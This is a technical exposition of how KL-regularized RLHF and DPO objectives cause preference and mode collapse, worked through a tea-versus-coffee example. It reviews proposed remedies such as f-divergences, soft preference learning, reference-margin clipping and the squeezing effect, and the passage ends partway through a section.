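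Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting that back into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal distribution.

Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to derive DPO. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, used it to argue that alignment has a built-in bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, add that each gradient step on the objective moves the model towards $\pi^*$. RLHF therefore in effect trains the model to copy a target distribution that combines people's preferences with the reference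 model's own probabilities.

### The rule for two answers

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it cancels when we divide the probability of one answer by that of another:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

The log-odds of two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The aligned model's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. The same rule holds for the total probabilities of the answers that recommend tea and those that recommend coffee, provided that all answers within each group have the same reward.

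Suppose 70% of people prefer tea, so the reward gap is 0.85. The supervised model gives tea a probability of only 1%, or log-odds of −4.60. With β = 1, the aligned model's log-odds are −4.60 + 0.85 = −3.75, which gives tea a probability of 2.3%. With β = 0.1, the reward gap is multiplied by ten, so the log-odds are −4.60 + 8.47 = 3.88 and the probability is 98%. The table gives the aligned model's probability of tea for this and other starting points.

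| Tea in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 41% | 98% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 98.6% | 99.98% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The model that starts at 1% switches from favouring coffee to favouring tea as β falls past 0.85/4.60, or about 0.18, where the two terms cancel. Both drinks keep a substantial share only in a narrow range around that value. Tea has 30% at β = 0.23 and 70% at β = 0.16. Developers can't simply choose a β in this range, because the range depends on the reference margin, which differs from prompt to prompt. If the reference model gives tea 99%, no value of β brings tea below 99%.

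### Why DPO has the same optimum

DPO never computes the reward, but its loss leads to the same rule. Suppose a share $p$ of labellers choose tea, and let $m$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$ be the log-odds of tea against coffee in the trained model and the reference model. The average loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma\big(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big) - (1-p) \log \sigma\big(-\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

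This is the cross-entropy for predicting which drink a labeller will choose. It is lowest when the predicted probability of tea equals the true share, so $\sigma(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})) = p$. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the last logarithm is the reward gap, so this is the same rule as in the previous part of the argument and gives the same numbers. A DPO model that starts with a 1% probability of tea also ends at 2.3% with β = 1 and at 98% with β = 0.1.

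The equivalence holds only if the Bradley-Terry model is right, the language model is flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training reaches that optimum, which often doesn't happen in real runs. The comparisons also have to show how people are divided. If the dataset has a single comparison for a prompt and nothing similar elsewhere, the share $p$ is either 0 or 1, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

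### Two routes to collapse

The rule adds the reference model's log-odds to the reward gap divided by β, and either term can make the aligned model one-sided. When β is large, the reference log-odds dominate, and the aligned model inherits any overconfidence from the supervised model. A small β makes the reward gap dominate, which turns a modest majority preference into near-unanimity even if the reference model is evenly split.

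The two routes can also lead to opposite answers. In the example that starts at 1% tea, inheritance favours coffee, which most people don't want, and amplification favours tea. An aligned model that recommends tea 98% of the time may therefore have started from a supervised model that was overconfident in coffee.

Which route matters more in practice depends on β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell) puts typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, amplification easily outweighs the bias of a reference model that gives tea a probability of 1%. However, only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so values of β from two projects are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

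The reference model's bias can still outweigh people's preferences at a typical β if those preferences are closely divided. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that chooses tea 1% of the time, the aligned model chooses tea 98% of the time if 70% of people prefer it, but only 37% of the time if 60% do, and 1.5% if 51% do.

The reference model's bias can also outweigh the preference data if the reference margin is very large, as it can be for long texts. At β = 0.1, a 70% majority adds 8.5 to the log-odds, but an average difference of 9% in token probability cancels that over 100 tokens. This calculation compares two particular texts, however. Many other texts make the same recommendations, and the total probability of each recommendation may be much closer to even.

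A well-balanced supervised model doesn't guarantee a well-balanced aligned model either. If the supervised model already gives tea exactly 70%, the aligned model gives it 84% at β = 1, because the preference for tea counts once through the reference model and again through the reward. The final split is 70/30 only when

$$m_{\text{ref}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) \log \frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

At β = 1, preference matching requires an evenly split reference model. At β = 0.1, the reference model must give tea, the majority's choice, a probability of about 0.05% to cancel the amplification. Reducing a supervised model's confidence therefore removes one cause of collapse, but it can't produce preference matching when β is small.

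### Zero probability and perfect reward models

If the reference model gives tea a probability of exactly zero, the aligned model must too. The penalty contains $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which is infinite for any answer that has some probability in the new model and none in the reference model, and no finite reward can offset it. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the same result, because it multiplies the reference probability, here zero, by a factor that depends on the reward.

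Xiao and colleagues used this case to define preference collapse formally. They describe the case as a reference preference of 99% against 1%, but their calculation sets the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The difference matters because a reference probability of 1% can rise to 98%, as in the table. A language model with finite logits never gives a token a probability of exactly 0.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from this that the KL penalty prevents collapse. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal model. The proof is correct, but those probabilities can be too small to matter in practice. With β = 1, a drink that starts at one in a million ends at about two in a million, so users will almost never see it.

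A better reward model wouldn't solve the problem. The one in the example already matches people's preferences, since its reward gap of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% preference for tea. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives tea 1%, the gap would have to be 5.44 for the aligned model to give tea 70%. The reward model would then have to predict, wrongly, that 99.6% of people prefer tea.

Xiao and colleagues contrast this with earlier explanations of one-sided models. Some researchers argued that a single reward function can't represent a diverse population, and others argued that reward models overfit their limited data. More data or several reward functions might help with those problems, but neither would remove the reference model from the formula.

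### Whether another penalty would help

The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Researchers often call it "mode-seeking", meaning that it favours distributions concentrated on a few likely answers. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL divergence, which is generally thought to keep probability spread out.

Both belong to a larger family, the f-divergences:

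$$D_f(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives the reverse KL divergence, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives the forward KL divergence. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended DPO to several $f$-divergences, hoping to preserve more variety.

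Xiao and colleagues argue that no f-divergence removes the bias. Their two-answer formula multiplies each reference probability by $(f')^{-1}(r/\beta)$ and rescales, where $(f')^{-1}$ is the inverse of the derivative of $f$. But this formula leaves out a term. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and enforcing that with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ gives

$$r(y) - \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) - \lambda = 0, \qquad \pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

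The multiplier $\lambda$ sits inside the inverse function. For the reverse KL divergence, this function is an exponential, so $\lambda$ contributes only a common factor, which rescaling removes. For other divergences, rescaling afterwards gives an incorrect answer. Wang and colleagues first write the solution without $\lambda$, then switch to one that includes it.

Adding the same constant to every reward can't change which distribution is best, but it changes the result of the formula without $\lambda$, so that formula is wrong. With the forward KL divergence and an evenly split reference model, it gives tea 35% if the rewards are 1.85 and 1, and 73% if they are −0.50 and −1.35, although the gap is 0.85 in both cases. The correct solution with β = 1 gives 68% both times.

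Solving the forward version correctly for the running example gives these probabilities of tea:

| Tea in the reference model | β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 98.0% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% | 94.4% |

Much of Xiao and colleagues' conclusion still holds. With β = 1, the forward KL divergence leaves tea at only 5.1%, and it no longer matches preferences exactly even when the reference model gives both drinks equal probability. If people are evenly divided, the rewards are equal, and the corrected formula multiplies both reference probabilities by the same number. A reference model that gives coffee 99% then produces an aligned model that does the same, whatever the value of β and whichever of these divergences developers use.

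Their stronger claim, that collapse from a zero probability persists under every f-divergence, is false. The forward KL divergence doesn't penalise a model for giving probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that its optimum can therefore include such answers if they have the highest reward. In the drinks example with β = 0.1, tea's probability would rise from zero to 88%. Training by sampling might never reach that optimum, because a model that never suggests tea never receives the reward for it.

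The choice of penalty has a greater effect on majority amplification. At β = 0.1 with an even start, the forward KL divergence leaves coffee with 5.6%, compared with 0.02% under the reverse KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the standard reverse penalty contributes to diversity collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and that a better choice can reduce it. But a small β also concentrates the distribution under the forward penalty, leaving coffee with only 0.6% at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities matter more than the direction of the divergence.

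### Explanations that blame the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective rather than to an overconfident supervised model. They argue that the objective developers choose favours a one-sided model, and that training produces one. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a difference of 0.1 between two rewards makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, even if the reference model gives both the same probability. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore produce a model with almost no variety.

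The researchers tested the log-odds rule in a small simulation. Two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model favoured the one with the lower reward, giving it a log-probability of −4.05 against −5.95 for the other. The rule predicts that the preference will flip at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. When the researchers trained policies at different values of β, the preference flipped between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

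These results are consistent with the argument about overconfidence, since both come from the same equation, but they limit what a better supervised model could achieve. The objective alone produces collapse when two answers have different rewards and β is small. Changing β has no effect on the imbalance between answers with equal rewards, such as two correct solutions to a maths problem, because that imbalance comes entirely from the reference model.

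GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good answers. It picks one good answer $z$, usually the one that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every answer $y$ above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The added term exactly cancels the reference model's preference among the good answers, so all of them become equally likely at the optimum. In experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, this raised both diversity and quality. However, if tea and coffee both passed the threshold, MARA would produce an even split and lose the information that 70% of people prefer tea.

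Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and blame reward maximisation itself. Under exact gradient steps on average reward, they show that the log-odds of two outcomes change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Each outcome's push is proportional to its own probability, so common outcomes get larger updates than rare ones.

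For tea and coffee, the rate is $2p(1-p)$ times the reward gap, where $p$ is the probability of tea. A model that starts at 1% tea begins to learn about 25 times more slowly than one that starts at 50%. It still moves towards tea, so the majority's preference eventually prevails, but later than it would from an even start.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. This is not true when there are only two possible answers and their rewards are equal, because both advantages are then zero and nothing changes. If there is also a third answer with a lower reward, the other two both have positive advantages, and the more common one becomes increasingly likely relative to the other. Their equation also omits the KL penalty. With the penalty included, exact gradient steps converge to $\pi^*$ instead of continuing towards certainty. Sinha and colleagues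 accept that the penalty opposes collapse, but say it needs careful tuning.

One proposed correction divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. Without a KL penalty, the outcome probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards. In one test, policies moved around a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that compares groups of sampled attempts, ended up in one region even with a bonus for exploration. The corrected version found all four, and the distance between the policy's distribution and the target fell from 0.028 to 0.003. The grid task has no example answers to imitate, so an overconfident supervised model can't have caused GRPO's collapse.

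Making probabilities proportional to rewards isn't the same as matching preferences. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so rewards of 1.85 and 1 describe the same 70/30 preference as rewards of 0.85 and 0. Sinha and colleagues' method would give tea 65% with the first pair of rewards and 100% with the second. To get 70% with both, developers would have to make probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$ instead of $r$.

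### Raters' taste for familiar text

A further explanation starts with the people who compare the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar, predictable text, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \eta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\eta$ is the strength of the bias. Zhang and colleagues write it as α. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

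$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \eta/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

When raters favour familiar answers, the exponent on the reference probabilities is greater than 1, so the aligned model inherits a sharpened version of the reference distribution. If two answers are equally useful, training raises the odds of the more familiar one, whereas with unbiased raters the odds would stay the same as in the reference model.

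To measure the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality with two pretrained models and estimated the strength of the bias at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

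The $\eta$ estimate of 0.57 used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the equivalent $\eta$ is smaller for longer answers. With a β of 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 for one-token answers. If a reference model split two equally useful one-token answers 60 to 40, the aligned model would split them 94 to 6, so even a mild lean would lead to collapse. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent $\eta$ is 0.0057, and the exponent is only about 1.06. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the bias exists than that it is a main cause of collapse in long answers.

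Equally correct answers may also differ in usefulness. Typical text may be clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to find it more helpful. Zhang and colleagues treat the pretrained model as the reference, whereas developers normally use the supervised model. When they do, the bias sharpens the supervised model's distribution only where the two models favour the same answers.

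If the bias is real, better reward modelling would preserve it, because an accurate reward model learns whatever raters prefer. Skobelev and colleagues make this point when discussing the result, and add that collecting more preference data doesn't remove the effect.

Zhang and colleagues also found that asking a model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, can recover much of the missing variety. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary prompts and recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for several states with probabilities, they gave probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appeared in a collection of pretraining text. An aligned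 model can therefore collapse on one prompt and still hold information about the alternatives. In the state example, that information is how often each name appears in text, which may differ from the share of people who prefer each answer.

### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

The KL penalty does two jobs at once, as a simple expansion shows:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

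The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards the model for spreading out its probability. The other term, a negative cross-entropy, rewards answers to which the reference model gives high probability. Since β multiplies both terms, developers who raise it to protect minority preferences also strengthen the reference model's influence.

Slocum and colleagues gave each term its own weight in a method called soft preference learning (SPL). The weight on entropy is $\alpha$, and β now applies only to the cross-entropy. Their version of the DPO loss is

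$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\alpha\, m_\theta - \beta\, m_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary DPO. The log-odds rule becomes

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ keeps the reward gap at its true size, which stops the aligned model from amplifying the majority preference. A small β then limits how much of the reference model's bias the aligned model inherits. With $\beta = 0.1$, reference models that choose tea 1%, 50% and 99% of the time lead to aligned models that choose it 60%, 70% and 79% of the time. No single value of β lets the ordinary KL penalty keep all three results this close to people's preferences.

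Removing the cross-entropy term would let the aligned model match preferences exactly. It would leave only an entropy term, which is essentially the regulariser that Xiao and colleagues proposed. But training also relies on the reference model to distinguish fluent language from other strings of tokens. Without it, avoiding nonsense would depend entirely on the reward model scoring it low enough.

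Raising $\alpha$ with β fixed is equivalent to raising the temperature of the DPO solution, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. It flattens the distribution without changing how the answers rank by probability. In the example that starts at 1% tea, the more likely drink still depends on whether β is above or below 0.18, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality as the entropy weight or the sampling temperature increased. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with token-level temperature in all nine combinations, and a better one than three common methods of cutting off unlikely tokens in six.

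A separate experiment used a supervised Mistral-7B model, trained on UltraFeedback with each method and allowed up to 128 attempts at each maths problem. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, SPL did 10% better than DPO and 4% better than DPO with a raised temperature. SPL matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. Ordinary DPO remained best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps.

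On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the supervised model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right. With a large enough entropy weight, SPL made that confidence more reliable than it was before preference optimisation, and the model answered about as accurately as it did with DPO. This supports the prediction that the ordinary penalty makes models too certain, but the evidence comes from questions that have correct answers.

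The best results came from values of $\alpha$ between β and 1. At higher values, answer quality began to fall. Slocum and colleagues suggest that label noise may be one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Giving extra weight to the majority then corrects for errors, as a vote among unreliable judges does, but on questions of taste it would erase a real minority view.

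### Several reference models

Another way to reduce the influence of an overconfident supervised model is to use more than one reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution when the objective charges a separate KL penalty for each, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta} \prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)^{w_i}$$

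The combined reference is a weighted geometric mean of the individual models, so its log-odds are the weighted average of theirs. If one model gives tea 1% and another gives it 99%, an equally weighted combination gives it 50%, and with β = 1 the aligned model then gives it 70%.

A geometric mean is very sensitive to low probabilities. If one model gives tea 1% and the other 50%, the combined reference gives tea only 9%, and the aligned model gives it 19%. If either model gives tea zero, the combination does too. Adding a reference model can therefore exclude answers that the original allowed.

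The forward KL divergence replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary average, which keeps any answer that at least one model allows. In the example with 1% and 50%, the combined reference gives tea a probability of 25.5%, and the aligned model gives it 47% with β = 1. Under the paper's assumptions, the reverse version has a better guarantee on how quickly training approaches its own optimum. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ preference comparisons, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the forward version.

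These results are theoretical. An earlier practical method by Le and colleagues (2024) used an approximation because they had no exact solution for several reference models. In the same example, their approximation would give tea about 3% in the combined reference instead of 9%, which is even closer to the figure from the model that gives tea the lowest probability.

Using several reference models helps only if their biases differ. Supervised models trained on similar data are likely to favour the same drink, and if they all give coffee 99%, so does their average. Even a perfectly balanced combination would not reduce majority amplification, because the formula still divides the reward gap by β.

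## What DPO's updates do from a concentrated start

Real DPO runs are short and may stop far from the exact solution. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one pass over about 61,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or fewer than 500 updates. If each pair has only one label, no finite margin minimises the loss, so the final margin depends on when the developers stop training.

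Even fully minimising the DPO loss would not determine how much probability the model gives to answers outside the preference pair, as likelihood displacement shows. That amount depends on the individual updates in the training run, which depend on where the model starts.

### The gradient and its weight

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(u)$, with $u = \beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference margin is a constant because the reference model is frozen. The chain rule then gives

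$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\omega\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad \omega = \sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each update pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, scales both pushes.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so $m_\theta = m_{\text{ref}}$ and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the supervised model already ranks correctly by a wide margin gets the same weight as one it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin. From then on, each pair's weight depends only on how far its margin has moved since the start.

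### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

Suppose the supervised model strongly favours the answer that the labeller rejected, with a reference margin of −40, and β is 0.1. Training raises the model's own margin towards zero, where the two answers become equally likely:

| Model's margin | DPO loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −30 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| −20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
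| −10 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

When the margin reaches −10, the loss has fallen by 93% and the weight is a tenth of its starting value. But the model still gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. If the margin moves at a speed proportional to the weight, closing the last ten units of the gap takes about 13 times as long as closing the first ten. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

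Whether it is a fault depends on how much labellers agree. If 70% of them chose the answer that the reference model disfavours, DPO's optimum is a margin of −40 + 8.5 = −31.5, and the ranking stays wrong even with perfect training. More than 98% would have to agree before the optimum ranked this pair correctly. When labellers are divided, the changing weights balance the pushes from the two groups. The weights stop the model short of its optimum only when the labels are nearly unanimous, or when the dataset contains one label per pair and so looks unanimous.

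The effect also requires β times the reference margin to be large in magnitude. In the drinks example, with tea at 1% and a margin of −4.6, the weight is still 0.39 when the two drinks become equally likely. With a margin of −40 but a β of 0.01, it is 0.40. Margins of −40 arise in long texts, and not always from overconfidence. If the chosen answer is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one and each extra token has a probability of about 37%, the extra length alone produces a margin of −40.

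An early measurement suggested that DPO seldom corrects such pairs. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and checked which answer in each training pair had the higher probability. When held-out loss was lowest, the Pythia model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally misranked. DPO had mostly widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

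Chen and colleagues also proved that a model corrects a misranked pair only once its loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(-\beta m_{\text{ref}})$ or below, which is the 0.018 in the last row of the table. The average loss can therefore be low while many rankings remain wrong. They then compared two public models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B and Tulu-2-7B, with the exact solution. Each model ranked 42% of the pairs in a separate dataset correctly, whereas the exact solution would typically have ranked about 99% correctly. This comparison is less direct than the Pythia run because the exact solution assumes perfect training on preferences the two models may never have seen.

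These models are now old, and a model that ranks answers correctly doesn't necessarily write good ones. In the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers rose together at first. As the parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising, but the judge preferred the model's answers less often. Forcing the model to correct every wrong ranking could therefore make its answers worse.

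### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues found that misranked pairs are still common with newer models. They computed reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even the best version, already aligned with SimPO (a method that uses no reference model), gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes one line of the loss by replacing the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative:

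$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - \max\{0, m_{\text{ref}}\})\big)\big]$$

When the reference model ranks a pair correctly, the weight is the same as DPO's. When it ranks a pair wrongly, the weight depends on the model's own margin. In the example above, the weight starts at 0.98 instead of DPO's 0.50 and is still 0.73 at a margin of −10, where DPO's is 0.05. Under the same assumption about speed, the model would close the whole gap about twelve times as fast as with DPO.

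Yuan and colleagues trained the same supervised Llama-3-8B model with each loss, using identical settings. On held-out pairs, the HyPO model gave the chosen answer the higher probability 60.4% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions, HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time.

The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that, besides clipping, uses the SimPO-aligned model as the reference and requires an extra margin of 10 on every pair. Across four win rates for Llama-3 models, this version beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points, while clipping alone beat DPO by 4.7, about half as much.

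Clipping also changes the optimum when preferences are divided. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, β is 1, and the dataset contains comparisons in both directions. If the reference model gives tea 1%, DPO's optimum is 2.3% tea and HyPO's is about 57%. But if the reference model gives tea 99%, HyPO's optimum is still 99.3%. Clipping removes the reference model's influence only from the comparisons that it ranks wrongly. In the second case, those are the comparisons where labellers chose coffee, and the ones where they chose tea keep their full reference margin of 4.6. HyPO can therefore restore a majority preference that the supervised model has suppressed, but it does little for a suppressed minority preference.

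Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other response, clipping strengthens the push towards the wrongly labelled one.

### The squeezing effect

A concentrated start also affects answers that don't appear in the pair. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, most of the freed probability goes to whichever answer was already most likely. They called this the squeezing effect.

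The arithmetic is that of the SFT push with its sign reversed. Pushing down answer $i$ with step size $s$ changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_k = s\,(p_k - d_k)$$

where $d_k$ is 1 for the penalised answer and 0 for the others. The penalised answer's logit falls by $s(1 - p_i)$. Every other logit rises in proportion to that answer's own probability, so the most likely answer gets the largest boost.

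Take four answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and push down the last with a step of 1. The logits change by +0.90, +0.05, +0.04 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change and rescaling gives the first row of this table:

| Probabilities before | Answer pushed down | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 | Fourth | 0.958, 0.023, 0.018, 0.002 |
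| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | Fourth | 0.333, 0.303, 0.274, 0.091 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 | First | 0.886, 0.057, 0.045, 0.011 |

In the first row, the second and third answers lose more than half of their probability although nothing penalised them. The top answer gains nearly 0.058, and about 85% of that comes from these two answers, since the penalised answer had almost no probability to lose. In the second row, where the start is nearly even, the same penalty raises the probability of all three other answers.

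For a small step, a simple condition separates the two outcomes. An answer $j$ that training doesn't penalise gains probability only if

$$p_j > \sum_k p_k^2 - p_i$$

The sum is the model's collision probability, which is 0.81 in the first row and 0.25 in the second. An answer therefore needs a probability above 0.80 to gain when training starts from the concentrated model, but only above 0.03 when it starts from the nearly even one. This threshold is higher for every alternative when the supervised model has lost variety, and it also rises when the penalised answer is less likely.

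Ren and Sutherland proved that the penalised answer always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. Whether the rest gain or lose depends on the distribution. In a simulation with 50 options, they pushed down one whose probability was already about 0.00001. The probability of the most likely option rose sharply, and even fairly likely options lost probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, a follow-up, attributes the effect to directions in logit space where the loss curves steeply.

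When training penalises the model's most likely answer (third row of the table), the other answers all gain, but the penalised answer falls only from 0.90 to 0.886, because the push on an answer is proportional to 1 minus its probability. How likely the rejected answers are depends on the training data. In offline training, they come from a fixed set, often written by other models or people, so the model being trained may give them very low probability. On-policy training penalises answers that the current model has just produced, which are usually among its more likely ones. Ren and Sutherland suggest this difference as one reason why on-policy versions of DPO often work better.

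### What the chosen answer cancels

The table leaves out half of each DPO update, the push on the chosen answer. If the two answers are single tokens in the same context, the two pushes add up to

$$s\,(d^{w}_k - p_k) + s\,(p_k - d^{l}_k) = s\,(d^{w}_k - d^{l}_k)$$

where $d^w$ and $d^l$ mark the chosen and rejected tokens. The probabilities cancel, and every other logit stays where it was. Starting again from 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, suppose a labeller chose the second answer over the fourth. One step with both pushes gives 0.834, 0.126, 0.037 and 0.003. The chosen answer more than doubles and the favourite loses ground, so there is no squeezing.

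The effect therefore doesn't occur for one-word answers such as "tea" and "coffee", at least in this simplified calculation, but it can occur for longer ones. Suppose the chosen answer is "I'd suggest tea" and the rejected one is "I'd suggest coffee with milk". At the word where they first differ, the pushes cancel as above. But the update also pushes down "with" and "milk" after "coffee", where the chosen answer has no words to push up. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation, argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, and leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

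The squeezed probability goes to the most likely next token in each of these contexts, whether or not people prefer it. This can deepen an imbalance that the preference data don't cover. But the calculation applies to one position in a text, and it doesn't predict whether the model will recommend more tea or more coffee.

### Tracking where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked answers that the models were not trained on, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers, answers to other questions and random strings of words.

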